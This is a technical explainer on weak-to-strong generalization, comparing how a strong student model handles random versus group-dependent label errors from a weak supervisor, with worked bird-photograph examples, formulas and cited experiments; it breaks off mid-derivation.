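# Random and group-dependent errors in weak labels: which ones a strong student corrects

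## What are weak labels, and in what ways can they be wrong?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of the species or film reviews marked positive or negative. Correct labels cost money, and for some tasks nobody can supply them reliably. Practitioners therefore often take labels from a cheaper or less capable source, such as a crowd worker, a hand-written rule or a small model. Such a source is called a weak supervisor, and the labels it produces, some of which are wrong, are called weak labels.

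*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a simple example of weak labels. A rule for classifying sentiment marks every text that contains "incredible" as positive and every text that contains "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. The rule makes mistakes, such as marking "an incredible waste of an evening" as positive. Yet a simple classifier trained on these labels, using a pretrained language model's representations of the texts, becomes more accurate than the rule, even on texts that contain one of the two words. This is an example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a more capable pretrained model, the strong student, trains only on weak labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor that produced them.

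### The weak-to-strong set-up

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in three steps. First, they fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels for some task, to serve as the weak supervisor. (Pretraining is long initial training on general data, and fine-tuning is short further training on one task.) Then they ran the supervisor on fresh examples and kept its predictions as the weak labels. The examples have to be fresh because a model can memorise the answers to its own training examples, so its errors on those would be poor evidence of its errors elsewhere. Finally, they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.

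To see how well the student did, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels. The accuracy of that copy is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is 90% accurate, the ceiling is 98% and the student reaches 94%. The student has gained 4 of the 8 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

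People now steer AI systems largely by judging their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Nobody can reliably check a million lines of intricate code from a system more capable than its overseers. The experiment is an analogy for this AI safety problem, with the small model standing in for the human overseer and the large model for the future system. Because the test tasks have correct labels, the experimenters can measure errors that a real overseer could not.

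On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4. They usually recovered only about a tenth on reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23, while AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

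Burns and colleagues suspected that results depend heavily on the structure of the supervisor's errors and on how easily the student can copy them. They also saw that this is where the analogy between small models and human supervisors is weakest. Small models may err in different ways than people do, and a future system that has learned a great deal about human behaviour may copy human mistakes more easily than today's large models copy those of small ones. A good PGR in the laboratory could then overstate how well the method would work with human supervisors.

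### Features and groups

A classifier can use both the bird and the background to predict the species in a photograph. The bird is a core feature, which means it determines the correct label in every photograph. The background is a spurious feature, which means it agrees with the correct label in most of the data without determining it. For example, ducks usually appear on water and sparrows usually do not. The photographs where the background points to the right species form the majority group, and the rarer ones where it points to the wrong species form the minority group. The minority photographs need not be any harder to classify for someone who looks at the bird.

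In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset on this pattern, called Waterbirds. They placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a standard image network on the dataset's own labels, without a weak supervisor. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

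That second kind of figure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group. A small group hardly affects the average, so average accuracy can be high even when the model fails on nearly every member of that group. Sagawa and colleagues also tried group DRO, which trains against the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 86.0%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for group DRO and an average accuracy of 93.5%. But group DRO requires knowing which group each training photograph belongs to.

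*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the birds with synthetic data. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, each either +1 or −1. Examples with a = y are the majority, and examples with a = −y are the minority. The model's input is a set of noisy measurements of y and another of a, and the experimenters choose how noisy each set is. In their standard simulation, the majority makes up 90% of the 3,000 training points, and the noise in the measurements of y has a hundred times the variance of the noise in the measurements of a, so the spurious attribute is much easier to infer than the label.

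Weak-to-strong training uses one labelled dataset to train the supervisor and a fresh one that the supervisor labels for the student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives each dataset its own minority fraction, because the two may differ. For example, a supervisor may be trained on photographs in which cows are almost always in a pasture, then have to label photographs in which they often are not.

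### Kinds of label error

Let x be the input, y its correct label, ỹ the weak label and K the number of classes. The kinds of error differ in what the probability of a wrong label can depend on.

Under symmetric label noise, every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, whatever the example, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, so P(ỹ = j | y = i) = δ/(K − 1) for each wrong class j. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, distinguish this version, which always switches to a wrong class, from one that draws a new label from all classes, including the correct one. With two classes, if someone redraws 10% of the labels by coin toss, only about 5% of all labels end up wrong.

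Class-dependent errors vary with the correct class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog, which a labeller is more likely to label as a cat than as a fish. A K × K transition matrix, where K is the number of classes, describes such errors completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. Because this probability depends only on the class, a blurred photograph of a dog is as likely to be mislabelled as a clear one.

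Group-dependent errors also vary with the group g, so the formula becomes P(ỹ | y, g). Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) studied them as a fairness problem in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. In one of their worked examples, all the labels in group A are correct, but a negative instance in group B has a 70% chance of being labeled positive. Their real-world examples include cancer diagnoses, which are often less accurate for women and people on low incomes. When a spurious feature such as the background misleads the supervisor, the minority group has the higher error rate.

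The most general errors are instance-dependent, P(ỹ | x, y), where anything in the individual example may raise or lower the risk of a wrong label. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) count group-dependent errors as one kind of instance-dependent error and show that ordinary human mistakes are instance-dependent too. They paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with three workers labeling each image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. The mistakes depended on what was in the picture, in a way that no transition matrix could capture.

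Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give recent evidence that the distinction matters even when the error rate is known. They degraded images with effects such as blur, fog and low contrast, then had a pool of classifiers label them, so that they knew what had caused the errors. For example, a dog that loses contrast loses its fur and snout and starts to look like a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on some of these datasets in ways that they did not when unreliable classifiers caused errors at comparable rates.

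### Why "noise" is a loose word for a model's mistakes

A trained model's weights are fixed, so its prediction is a function of the input, and it gives the same photograph the same label every time. All these families describe errors with probabilities, but for any given input the chance of an error is either 0 or 1. Lang and colleagues point out that in weak supervision generally, no outside process corrupts the labels; certain inputs simply get the wrong one. A language model's labels can vary if it samples its answers, but the experimenter can switch sampling off. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues took their weak labels at temperature 0, where a model returns its most probable answer.

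In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, the probabilities come from drawing a classifier at random from a pool. The average of the pool's predictions is the expected prediction of a classifier drawn this way. Once a single classifier is chosen and kept, the draw adds no more randomness. This is the usual situation in weak-to-strong training, which normally has only one supervisor.

Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. Burns and colleagues describe their supervisors' errors as instance-dependent, while Lang and colleagues say that even this term arguably does not fit, since it suggests a chance process. The disagreement is partly about words, because an error that always or never occurs on a given example still has a probability, 1 or 0. Treating the errors as random can also be useful. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues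 on Anthropic's experiment, describes a method that estimates the supervisor's error rate from clues such as its confidence, then revises the labels. The probabilities in this method measure what the student's trainers do not know about the supervisor. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data but brought no significant gain at production scale.

But part of the disagreement is substantive. A fixed supervisor always gives the same input the same label, so on the inputs it gets wrong, the wrong label is certain and asking again does not help. Any argument that needs the correct label to be the more likely one at every input therefore fails for such a supervisor.

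Determinism also means that the errors follow a rule a student could in principle learn. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly and score a PGR of 0. In practice, the rule may be too complex to learn from the available examples, which makes the errors as unpredictable to the student as random ones. An imitable error is one that the student can predict from the input and therefore learn to reproduce. Whether an error is imitable depends on the student and its data as well as on the supervisor, so it can't be determined from the error's formal type alone.

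### Two labellers, both 90% accurate

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of two bird species, 5,000 of each. In 9,000 of them, the bird appears against its species' usual background. In the other 1,000, 500 of each species, it appears against the other species' usual background.

Labeller A can identify every bird but flips a random 10% of its labels. Labeller B ignores the bird and names the species that usually appears with the background, so it is right on all 9,000 majority photographs and wrong on all 1,000 minority photographs.

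| | Majority group (9,000) | Minority group (1,000) | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 90% (about 900 wrong) | 90% (about 100 wrong) | 90% |
| Labeller B | 100% (none wrong) | 0% (1,000 wrong) | 90% |

The worst-group accuracy of A is therefore about 90%, and that of B is 0%. A transition matrix would not show this difference, because both labellers give each species the wrong name 10% of the time. B is an extreme case, but the early-stopped network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in 2019 would make a labeller much like it, with an accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group.

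Suppose we train the same strong student twice, once on A's labels and once on B's. Each time it sees 10,000 photographs and 10,000 names, 1,000 of them wrong, and nothing marks which ones. PGR alone can't show how the student's errors are spread between the groups. With a ceiling of 98%, a student with 94% overall accuracy scores 0.5 under either labeller, whether it is 94% accurate in both groups or perfect on the majority and 40% accurate on the minority. Does the student learn to recognise the birds or the backgrounds when it trains on A's labels, and which does it learn from B's?

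## Why do random label errors largely average out?

Labeller A's mistakes don't depend on what a photograph shows. The correct name is still the more common label for every combination of bird and background, so a student that learns the most common label for each will learn to recognise birds.

### The more likely label stays the same

Call the two species 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the correct label for an input is 1. For a clear photograph p is 0 or 1, and for a blurred one it may lie in between. Now suppose someone flips each label with probability r, whatever the input. The student can see label 1 in two ways. Either the correct label is 1 and has survived, with probability (1 − r)p, or the correct label is 0 and has flipped, with probability r(1 − p). The total probability q of seeing label 1 is therefore

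q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2).

As long as r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is. A student that estimates q accurately and picks the more likely label therefore makes the same choices as one trained only on correct labels, without needing to know r. At A's flip rate of 10%, a clear photograph of species 1 is labeled 1 with probability 0.9. At r = 1/2, every label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and above that the student learns to name the wrong species.

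Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this model of random errors in 1988, and the survey chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) still analyses it first.

The argument carries over to K classes if the errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong ones. Class k then appears with probability

q_k = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) p_k.

Random errors multiply every class's probability by the same number and add the same constant, so the ranking of the classes stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive. This holds when the error rate r is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. If 85% of the labels for an image are wrong, the correct class still gets 15% of them, while each wrong class gets only about 9.4%.

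### The price in data

Random errors make a finite sample less informative. Without errors, label 1 appears on every clear photograph of species 1 and on none of species 0, a difference of 1. With a flip rate of r, the difference shrinks to 1 − 2r. The random fluctuation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so n has to grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)² to keep the fluctuation equally small relative to the difference. A flip rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many examples as error-free labels would, 30% about 6 times as many, and 45% 100 times as many.

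Suppose a student classifies a new photograph by majority vote among 25 similar training examples, all of the same species, at r = 0.3. The vote is wrong only if 13 or more of the 25 labels are flipped, which happens about 1.7% of the time. A vote among five would be wrong 16% of the time, and a single label 30%. At r = 0.4, even a vote among 25 is wrong about 15% of the time.

A network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has to give neighbouring inputs roughly the same answer even when their labels disagree, which has much the same effect as taking a vote among those labels. This is also how a fixed labeller's errors can average out, even though it would give the same photograph the same label every time. Its labels on similar photographs take the place of repeated labels on one photograph, provided the errors on them are unrelated.

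Decision trees do hold votes. A tree sorts the examples into leaves and gives each leaf its most common label. According to *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016), the vote in a leaf fails with probability at most f once the leaf holds

n ≥ 2 ln(1/f) / (ρ²(1 − 2r)²)

examples, where ρ is the lead of the majority class before any flips. For the vote above, where ρ = 1, the formula asks for about 51 examples to guarantee what 25 in fact deliver, and the paper itself calls its bounds loose. The lead matters as much as the flips do. A leaf that splits 60 to 40 before the noise has ρ = 0.2 and needs 25 times as many examples as a pure one.

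The same factor appears when the task is to learn a whole rule. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a bound from Angluin in which the number of labels grows as d/(ε(1 − 2r)²), where d measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is and ε is the target error rate. Having several randomly chosen workers vote on each example, and then learning from the cleaned labels, takes about the same total number of labels.

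### Experiments with mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this on real networks in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they went up to α = 100. Only about 11 labels in every 101 were then correct, an error rate of 89%, compared with 90% for purely random labels. A four-layer convolutional network trained on these labels got 91% of the test digits right, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, got 40%. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every clean one, a 101-layer network reached 85%.

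These experiments added noisy labels without removing any correct ones, so the number of correct labels stayed the same. The added examples were also mostly repeats of the same images, so the network saw many labels for each image and could average them unusually directly. But the results were practically identical when the experimenters put the random labels on new images instead.

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, an increase of about five times. Dilution shrinks the signal to 1/(1 + α), so by the square law the total number of labels should grow as (1 + α)² and the number of clean labels as 1 + α. The predicted increase in clean labels from α = 10 to α = 50 is therefore 4.6 times, close to the measured one.

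Rolnick and colleagues attribute the effect to averaging during training. Each step changes the weights by the average of the updates from a batch of examples. Updates from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. In line with this, larger batches made the network more robust to label noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy stopped falling as the noise increased.

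They also skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. In some runs these were the classes that networks most often confuse with the correct one, in others the classes they least often confuse with it, and in others classes in random order. They raised the bias in steps until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until almost that point, so the correct label needed only a small lead.

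Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later extended a two-class result that Gábor Lugosi had published in 1992. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, they proved that a network whose probability estimates converge to the true ones as the data grow will reach the lowest possible error under symmetric noise, without any correction for the noise, at any noise rate below (K − 1)/K. Certain networks meet this convergence condition when their designers set up training suitably, but the proof does not cover every network that people train. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 did not enforce the condition, and accuracy still fell very slowly until the label error rate came near 90%.

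In a class-dependent version of the experiment, each class had a single wrong label, the next class in the list. The limit there was one half instead of nine tenths, because all of a class's errors went to the same wrong label.

Unequal flip rates can cause misclassifications even below the limit. If labels of species 1 flip 30% of the time and labels of species 0 flip 10% of the time, a photograph with probability p of showing species 1 is labeled 1 with probability q = 0.1 + 0.6p. Since q exceeds one half only when p exceeds two thirds, the student assigns a photograph with a 60% chance of showing species 1 to species 0. The long-run error can be twice the lowest possible, according to the formula Priebe and colleagues give for this case. The student still classifies clear photographs correctly because their p is 0 or 1.

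In all of these experiments, every image in a class was equally likely to be mislabelled. The results are therefore not direct evidence about a labeller like B, whose errors depend on the background.

### When the student memorises the errors

A large network can train until it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. At that point, it no longer averages out errors on the training photographs. Recent findings conflict on whether this hurts its performance on new photographs.

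Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network on synthetic images, each with one patch that carries the class and one patch of random noise. The network learns in two stages. It first learns the class patch, fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. Later it starts using the noise patches to fit the wrong labels, and its test error rises. This supports the common practice of early stopping. A larger network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped, went through the same two stages. But the theorem's test images reuse noise patches from the training set, so the wrong labels the network memorised are bound to cause errors on them.

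The newest result suggests the opposite. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled images, plus 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, and stopping early brought no visible gain. The pattern held when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

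They also solved a simpler model exactly, a kernel method, which learns with fixed features. Its outcome depends on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that fits individual labels. For one such kernel, early stopping helps only when more than about 26% of the labels are random, and then by a few tenths of a percentage point. It remains unexplained why large networks end up with a favourable balance. Still, weak-to-strong students are large networks, so fitting random errors may reduce their average accuracy only slightly. The cats and dogs experiment had no minority group, however, so it doesn't show how fitting random errors would affect accuracy on one.

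### Counting what each rule must memorise

A student that fits all 10,000 labels in the bird example can do so by adopting a general rule and memorising the exceptions. If labels flip at random with probability r, how many exceptions does each rule leave?

If the student classifies by species, the exceptions are the 10,000r flipped labels. If it classifies by background, the exceptions are the 9,000r flipped labels in the majority group and the 1,000(1 − r) unflipped labels in the minority group, where the background points to the wrong species. That makes 1,000 + 8,000r exceptions, which is 1,000(1 − 2r) more than under the species rule.

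| Flip rate r | Exceptions to the species rule | Exceptions to the background rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3,400 | 400 |
| 45% | 4,500 | 4,600 | 100 |

By this count, the species rule always has the lower total when r is below 1/2, but its advantage shrinks as the noise grows, so random errors weaken the preference for the species rule without reversing it.

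The count matters because training tends to favour solutions that memorise few examples. Sagawa and colleagues analysed this in 2020 for a linear model with many noise features, which it can use to fit individual examples. Training converges in direction to the smallest weights that fit every label, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example, in either group, whose core feature is too noisy to read correctly. If the minority is small and the core feature is noisy, using the spurious feature requires smaller weights, so the model adopts it and memorises the minority.

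The same pattern appeared in networks trained to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with gender as the spurious feature. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted the training set perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%. This happened without any added label errors and despite extra weight on the minority in training.

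A noisy core feature and a noisy label thus work differently. Suppose a student that looks at the bird misreads a share s of the photographs in each group, while the background is always easy to read. The species rule then has 10,000(r + s(1 − 2r)) exceptions, and the background rule has

10,000(1 − 2r)(0.1 − s)

more than that. The sign depends on whether s is below 0.1, the minority's share of the data. The flip rate r only scales the difference. So an unclear bird can reverse the preference, and random label errors, on the count alone, cannot.

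### How random errors can still favour the background

Exceptions are only part of the cost, since the rule itself also takes some weight to represent. Recognising a species from its plumage and beak is likely to take more than recognising water. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, put the two costs together for a linear classifier that can fit every label. In the terms of the bird example, the background rule has the smaller total weight if

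W_species − W_background ≥ 1,000(1 − 2r) · C,

where each W is the squared size of the weights that the rule needs and C is the average cost of memorising one example. The left side has nothing to do with the noise, while the right side shrinks as r grows. Say the background rule is simpler by the equivalent of 600 memorised labels. With correct labels that is not enough, because the background rule leaves 1,000 extra exceptions. Once r passes 20%, it leaves fewer than 600, and the preference flips.

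*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a simple spurious feature ends up dominating a more complex core feature when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. In this extreme case, no minority examples contradict the spurious feature, so the result shows how much simplicity can matter on its own.

Qiao and Low simulated the effect with 1,000 training examples, 1% of them from the minority. With correct labels, the classifier made almost no errors on minority test examples. As they flipped more labels, its minority error rose much faster than its majority error, and its decision boundary tilted towards the spurious feature. More data reduced the errors again, as the inequality predicts, because doubling the number of photographs also doubles the number of extra exceptions the background rule leaves. With unlimited data and a flip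 rate below one half, the classifier that uses the core feature remains the best, which matches the derivation at the start.

Qiao and Low also fine-tuned a pretrained network on real photographs. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. These are large losses for so little noise, but worst-group accuracy doesn't separate greater reliance on a spurious feature, such as the background, from poorer learning in general. They suspect that the mechanism is weaker in practice, because pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and because the spurious feature is not always the simpler one. In CelebA, gender may well be harder to learn than hair colour.

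Evenly spread errors may also do so much harm to the minority group because they can outnumber its correct labels. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 3,498 landbirds on land. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, about 50 of those waterbirds keep their correct label, while about 350 of the landbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds. Nearly seven in eight land photographs labelled "waterbird" then show landbirds. A student that compares each bird with similar birds can still correct these errors, because most of the similar birds have correct labels. But a training method that looks for the minority among labels that clash with the background, or among examples the model fits badly, will mostly find mislabelled examples.

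In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how random label flips affect group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 52.2% with 30% flipped. Their method, which weights training examples by their resemblance to a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, still reached 85.3% with 30% flipped. The training labels therefore still contained useful information about the minority groups despite the random errors.

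## Why does averaging fail when the errors fall on a minority group?

Suppose a labeller names every bird in the majority group correctly but mislabels a share e of the 1,000 minority photographs, giving the species that usually goes with the background. A student can again fit the labels by adopting a general rule and memorising the exceptions. Under the species rule, the exceptions are the 1,000e wrong minority labels. Under the background rule, they are the 1,000(1 − e) correct minority labels, so the background rule fits better once e exceeds one half.

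| Labels | Correct overall | Exceptions to the species rule | Exceptions to the background rule | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 40% of the minority | 96% | 400 | 600 | species |
| Wrong on 60% of the minority | 94% | 600 | 400 | background |
| Wrong on a random 30% of all photographs | 70% | 3,000 | 3,400 | species |

Labels that are 94% accurate can therefore teach the wrong rule, while labels that are 70% accurate teach the right one, given enough data.

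### The error rate among similar examples

Errors on the majority don't affect the choice between the two rules, because both rules give the same answer for every majority photograph and each wrong label there is an exception to both. The background rule therefore has 1,000(1 − 2e) more exceptions than the species rule, however many majority labels are wrong. If a labeller is wrong on 45% of the majority and 40% of the minority, only 55.5% of its labels are right, but the species rule still has fewer exceptions.

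Overall accuracy is less informative when the minority is smaller. Suppose a labeller makes no mistakes on the majority, and the minority makes up a share m of the data. The student switches from correcting the labeller's errors to copying them when half of the minority's labels are wrong, which corresponds to an overall accuracy of 1 − m/2. For a minority of 5%, that is 97.5%. Giving the minority photographs more weight in training does not help, because it multiplies the counts of correct and incorrect minority labels by the same number.

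A small minority also leaves fewer labels to average over. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. If each of their labels has an independent 40% chance of being wrong, there is about a 5% chance that more than half are wrong. In a group of 1,000, that chance is negligible.

Jo and colleagues tested random and group-dependent label errors on Waterbirds. One method they ran corrects each label by comparing the image with its nearest neighbours, then retrains the network's last layer. With 30% of all labels flipped at random, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%. When they flipped labels only in the two minority groups, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. The two groups make up about 5% of the training images, so even at 60% only about 3% of all labels were wrong, a tenth as many as in the random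 test.

On CelebA, where they flipped labels only for blond men, the same method fell from 79.4% to 63.7%, so a real system does not necessarily collapse when the error rate exceeds one half. Their own reweighting method still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds at a 60% error rate, but it also used a correctly labelled validation set, so it did not rely on the training labels alone.

### When the errors are random within each group

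The count above treats the errors within the minority as random. Wang and colleagues made this assumption precise. In each group, let u be the chance that a positive example gets a negative label, and v the chance that a negative example gets a positive one. Both rates can differ between groups, but within a group they depend on nothing else in the input. If an example has probability p of being positive, the probability of a positive label is

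q = v + (1 − u − v)p.

Wang and colleagues require u + v to be below 1, so that within a group, examples that are more likely to be positive also get positive labels more often. This does not guarantee that the more common label is correct. In their example from the first section, only group B's negative examples are mislabelled, at a rate of 70%. The sum is 0.7, which meets the condition, yet the best fit to group B's labels is to call everyone in the group positive. The condition reduces to an error rate below one half only when the two rates are equal.

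In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) inject label noise that matches the bird labeller's. With a chosen probability, they set the label to positive for members of one group and to negative for everyone else. If the groups are defined by background, this replaces some labels with the species that usually appears on that background, so only the minority labels become wrong, at the chosen rate.

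Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved a more general version of the one-half threshold in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. The flip rate can vary between inputs but must be the same for both classes at any given input. If it is below one half at every input, the most accurate classifier for the noisy labels is also the most accurate for the correct ones. The proof assumes a student that can represent any rule, and they warn that the result may fail for a more limited one.

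How much label noise can harm a student again depends on how far the flip rate is below one half. A student's excess error is its error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. According to Menon and colleagues, the excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times the excess error on noisy labels, where f is the highest flip rate at any input. A group with a flip rate of 45% makes this factor 10 for the whole dataset, although a second bound in the paper gives rare inputs less influence.

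The guarantee also applies only to plain accuracy, where the cut-off between classes is a probability of one half. Suppose a clinic wants to flag every patient with more than a 20% chance of a disease, and 30% of the diagnoses in one group are flipped at random. Even a patient in that group who is certainly healthy has a 30% chance of a positive label. To make the same decisions from the noisy labels, the clinic would need a cut-off of 38% for this group and a different cut-off for any group with a different error rate.

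Training can correct for flipped labels if each group's flip rate and each example's group are known. Wang and colleagues adapted an existing method that changes the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. When 30% of a group's labels are flipped in either direction, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. On average, this equals the loss for the correct label. At a flip rate of 45%, the multipliers grow to 5.5 and 4.5, so individual wrong labels cause much larger swings in the loss.

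Without such a correction, requiring equal performance across groups can make a classifier less accurate for every group. In a standard set of census records, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's labels unchanged. They then trained a classifier to have the same true positive rate for both sexes, measured against the noisy labels. This constraint lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were all correct.

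Wang and colleagues also derived a formula for how unequally a classifier treats groups when it appears to treat them equally on the noisy labels. Their proof assumes that once the noisy label is known, the correct label gives no further information about the classifier's output. This holds for a classifier that reproduces its labels, errors included, but not for one that has averaged the errors out. For a classifier that is always right, in a group with equal numbers of positives and negatives and 30% of labels flipped, their formula gives a true positive rate of 58% instead of 100%.

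### Why one half is an optimistic limit

Suppose the labeller is wrong on only 20% of the minority photographs, exactly those where the bird is small. A rule that always names the bird's species then disagrees with 200 labels. A rule that names the background's usual species when the bird is small and the background does not match, and the bird's species otherwise, agrees with every label. A student that can represent this second rule and has enough data to find it will copy every error. The same could happen if the labeller were wrong on 1% of the minority.

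The error rate must be below one half within each group of photographs that the student can distinguish from the others, but it is 100% among small birds on the wrong background. A fixed supervisor violates Menon and colleagues' condition at every input it gets wrong, so only correct labels on similar inputs can average out its errors.

The limit also drops when the bird is hard to recognise. Suppose the student misreads a share s of the birds in each group, without knowing which, while the background is always clear. Comparing the exceptions to the two rules again, the background rule becomes the better fit once e exceeds

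(m − s) / (2m(1 − s)),

where m is the minority's share of the data. With s = 0, this is one half. With a minority of 10% and 8% of birds misread, it is about 11%. The labels are then still almost 99% accurate.

A simpler background rule lowers the limit further. If it is again simpler by the equivalent of 600 memorised labels, then once e passes 20%, its 1,000(1 − 2e) extra exceptions no longer outweigh its simplicity. By this comparison, wrong labels on 2% of all photographs can be enough to make the student favour the background. A student whose pretrained features make the species easier to use than the background would tolerate an error rate above 50% in the minority.

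Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that no training method can remove the problem in general when errors may depend on both the input and the correct label. For any method, the worst-case error rate has a lower bound proportional to the average rate of wrong labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce that bound. Without further assumptions, plain training on the labels achieves the best possible guarantee. Doing better requires some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

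### The inherited and the filtered part of an error

Counting exceptions works for two simple rules. A more general account applies when the student predicts numbers and trains on squared loss, the average squared difference between its outputs and the labels. Let y be the correct function of the input, g the supervisor's function and d = g − y the supervisor's error. If the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a linear layer on top, then with unlimited data it finds the function closest to g among those it can represent. Mapping g to that closest function is a projection, written P.

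Projection is linear, so P(g) = P(y) + P(d), and the student's error is

P(g) − y = P(d) − (y − P(y)).

The first term is something the student can represent. The second is what remains of the correct function after the student's best fit, and a best fit leaves nothing that correlates with any function the student can represent. The squares therefore add without a cross term. Writing ‖·‖² for the average square over all inputs, we get

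student's error = ‖P(d)‖² + A, where A = ‖y − P(y)‖²

supervisor's error = ‖P(d)‖² + ‖d − P(d)‖².

The student reproduces P(d), the part of the supervisor's error d that it can represent, and filters out the rest. The student would have error A even with correct labels. It therefore has a lower error than its supervisor exactly when the filtered part, ‖d − P(d)‖², is larger than A.

The bird example shows the split at work. Let b be +1 or −1 for the species and h be +1 or −1 for the background that usually goes with it, so that h = b in the majority and h = −b in the minority. If the labeller is wrong at random on a share e of the minority, its average label for each combination is

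(1 − e)b + e·h.

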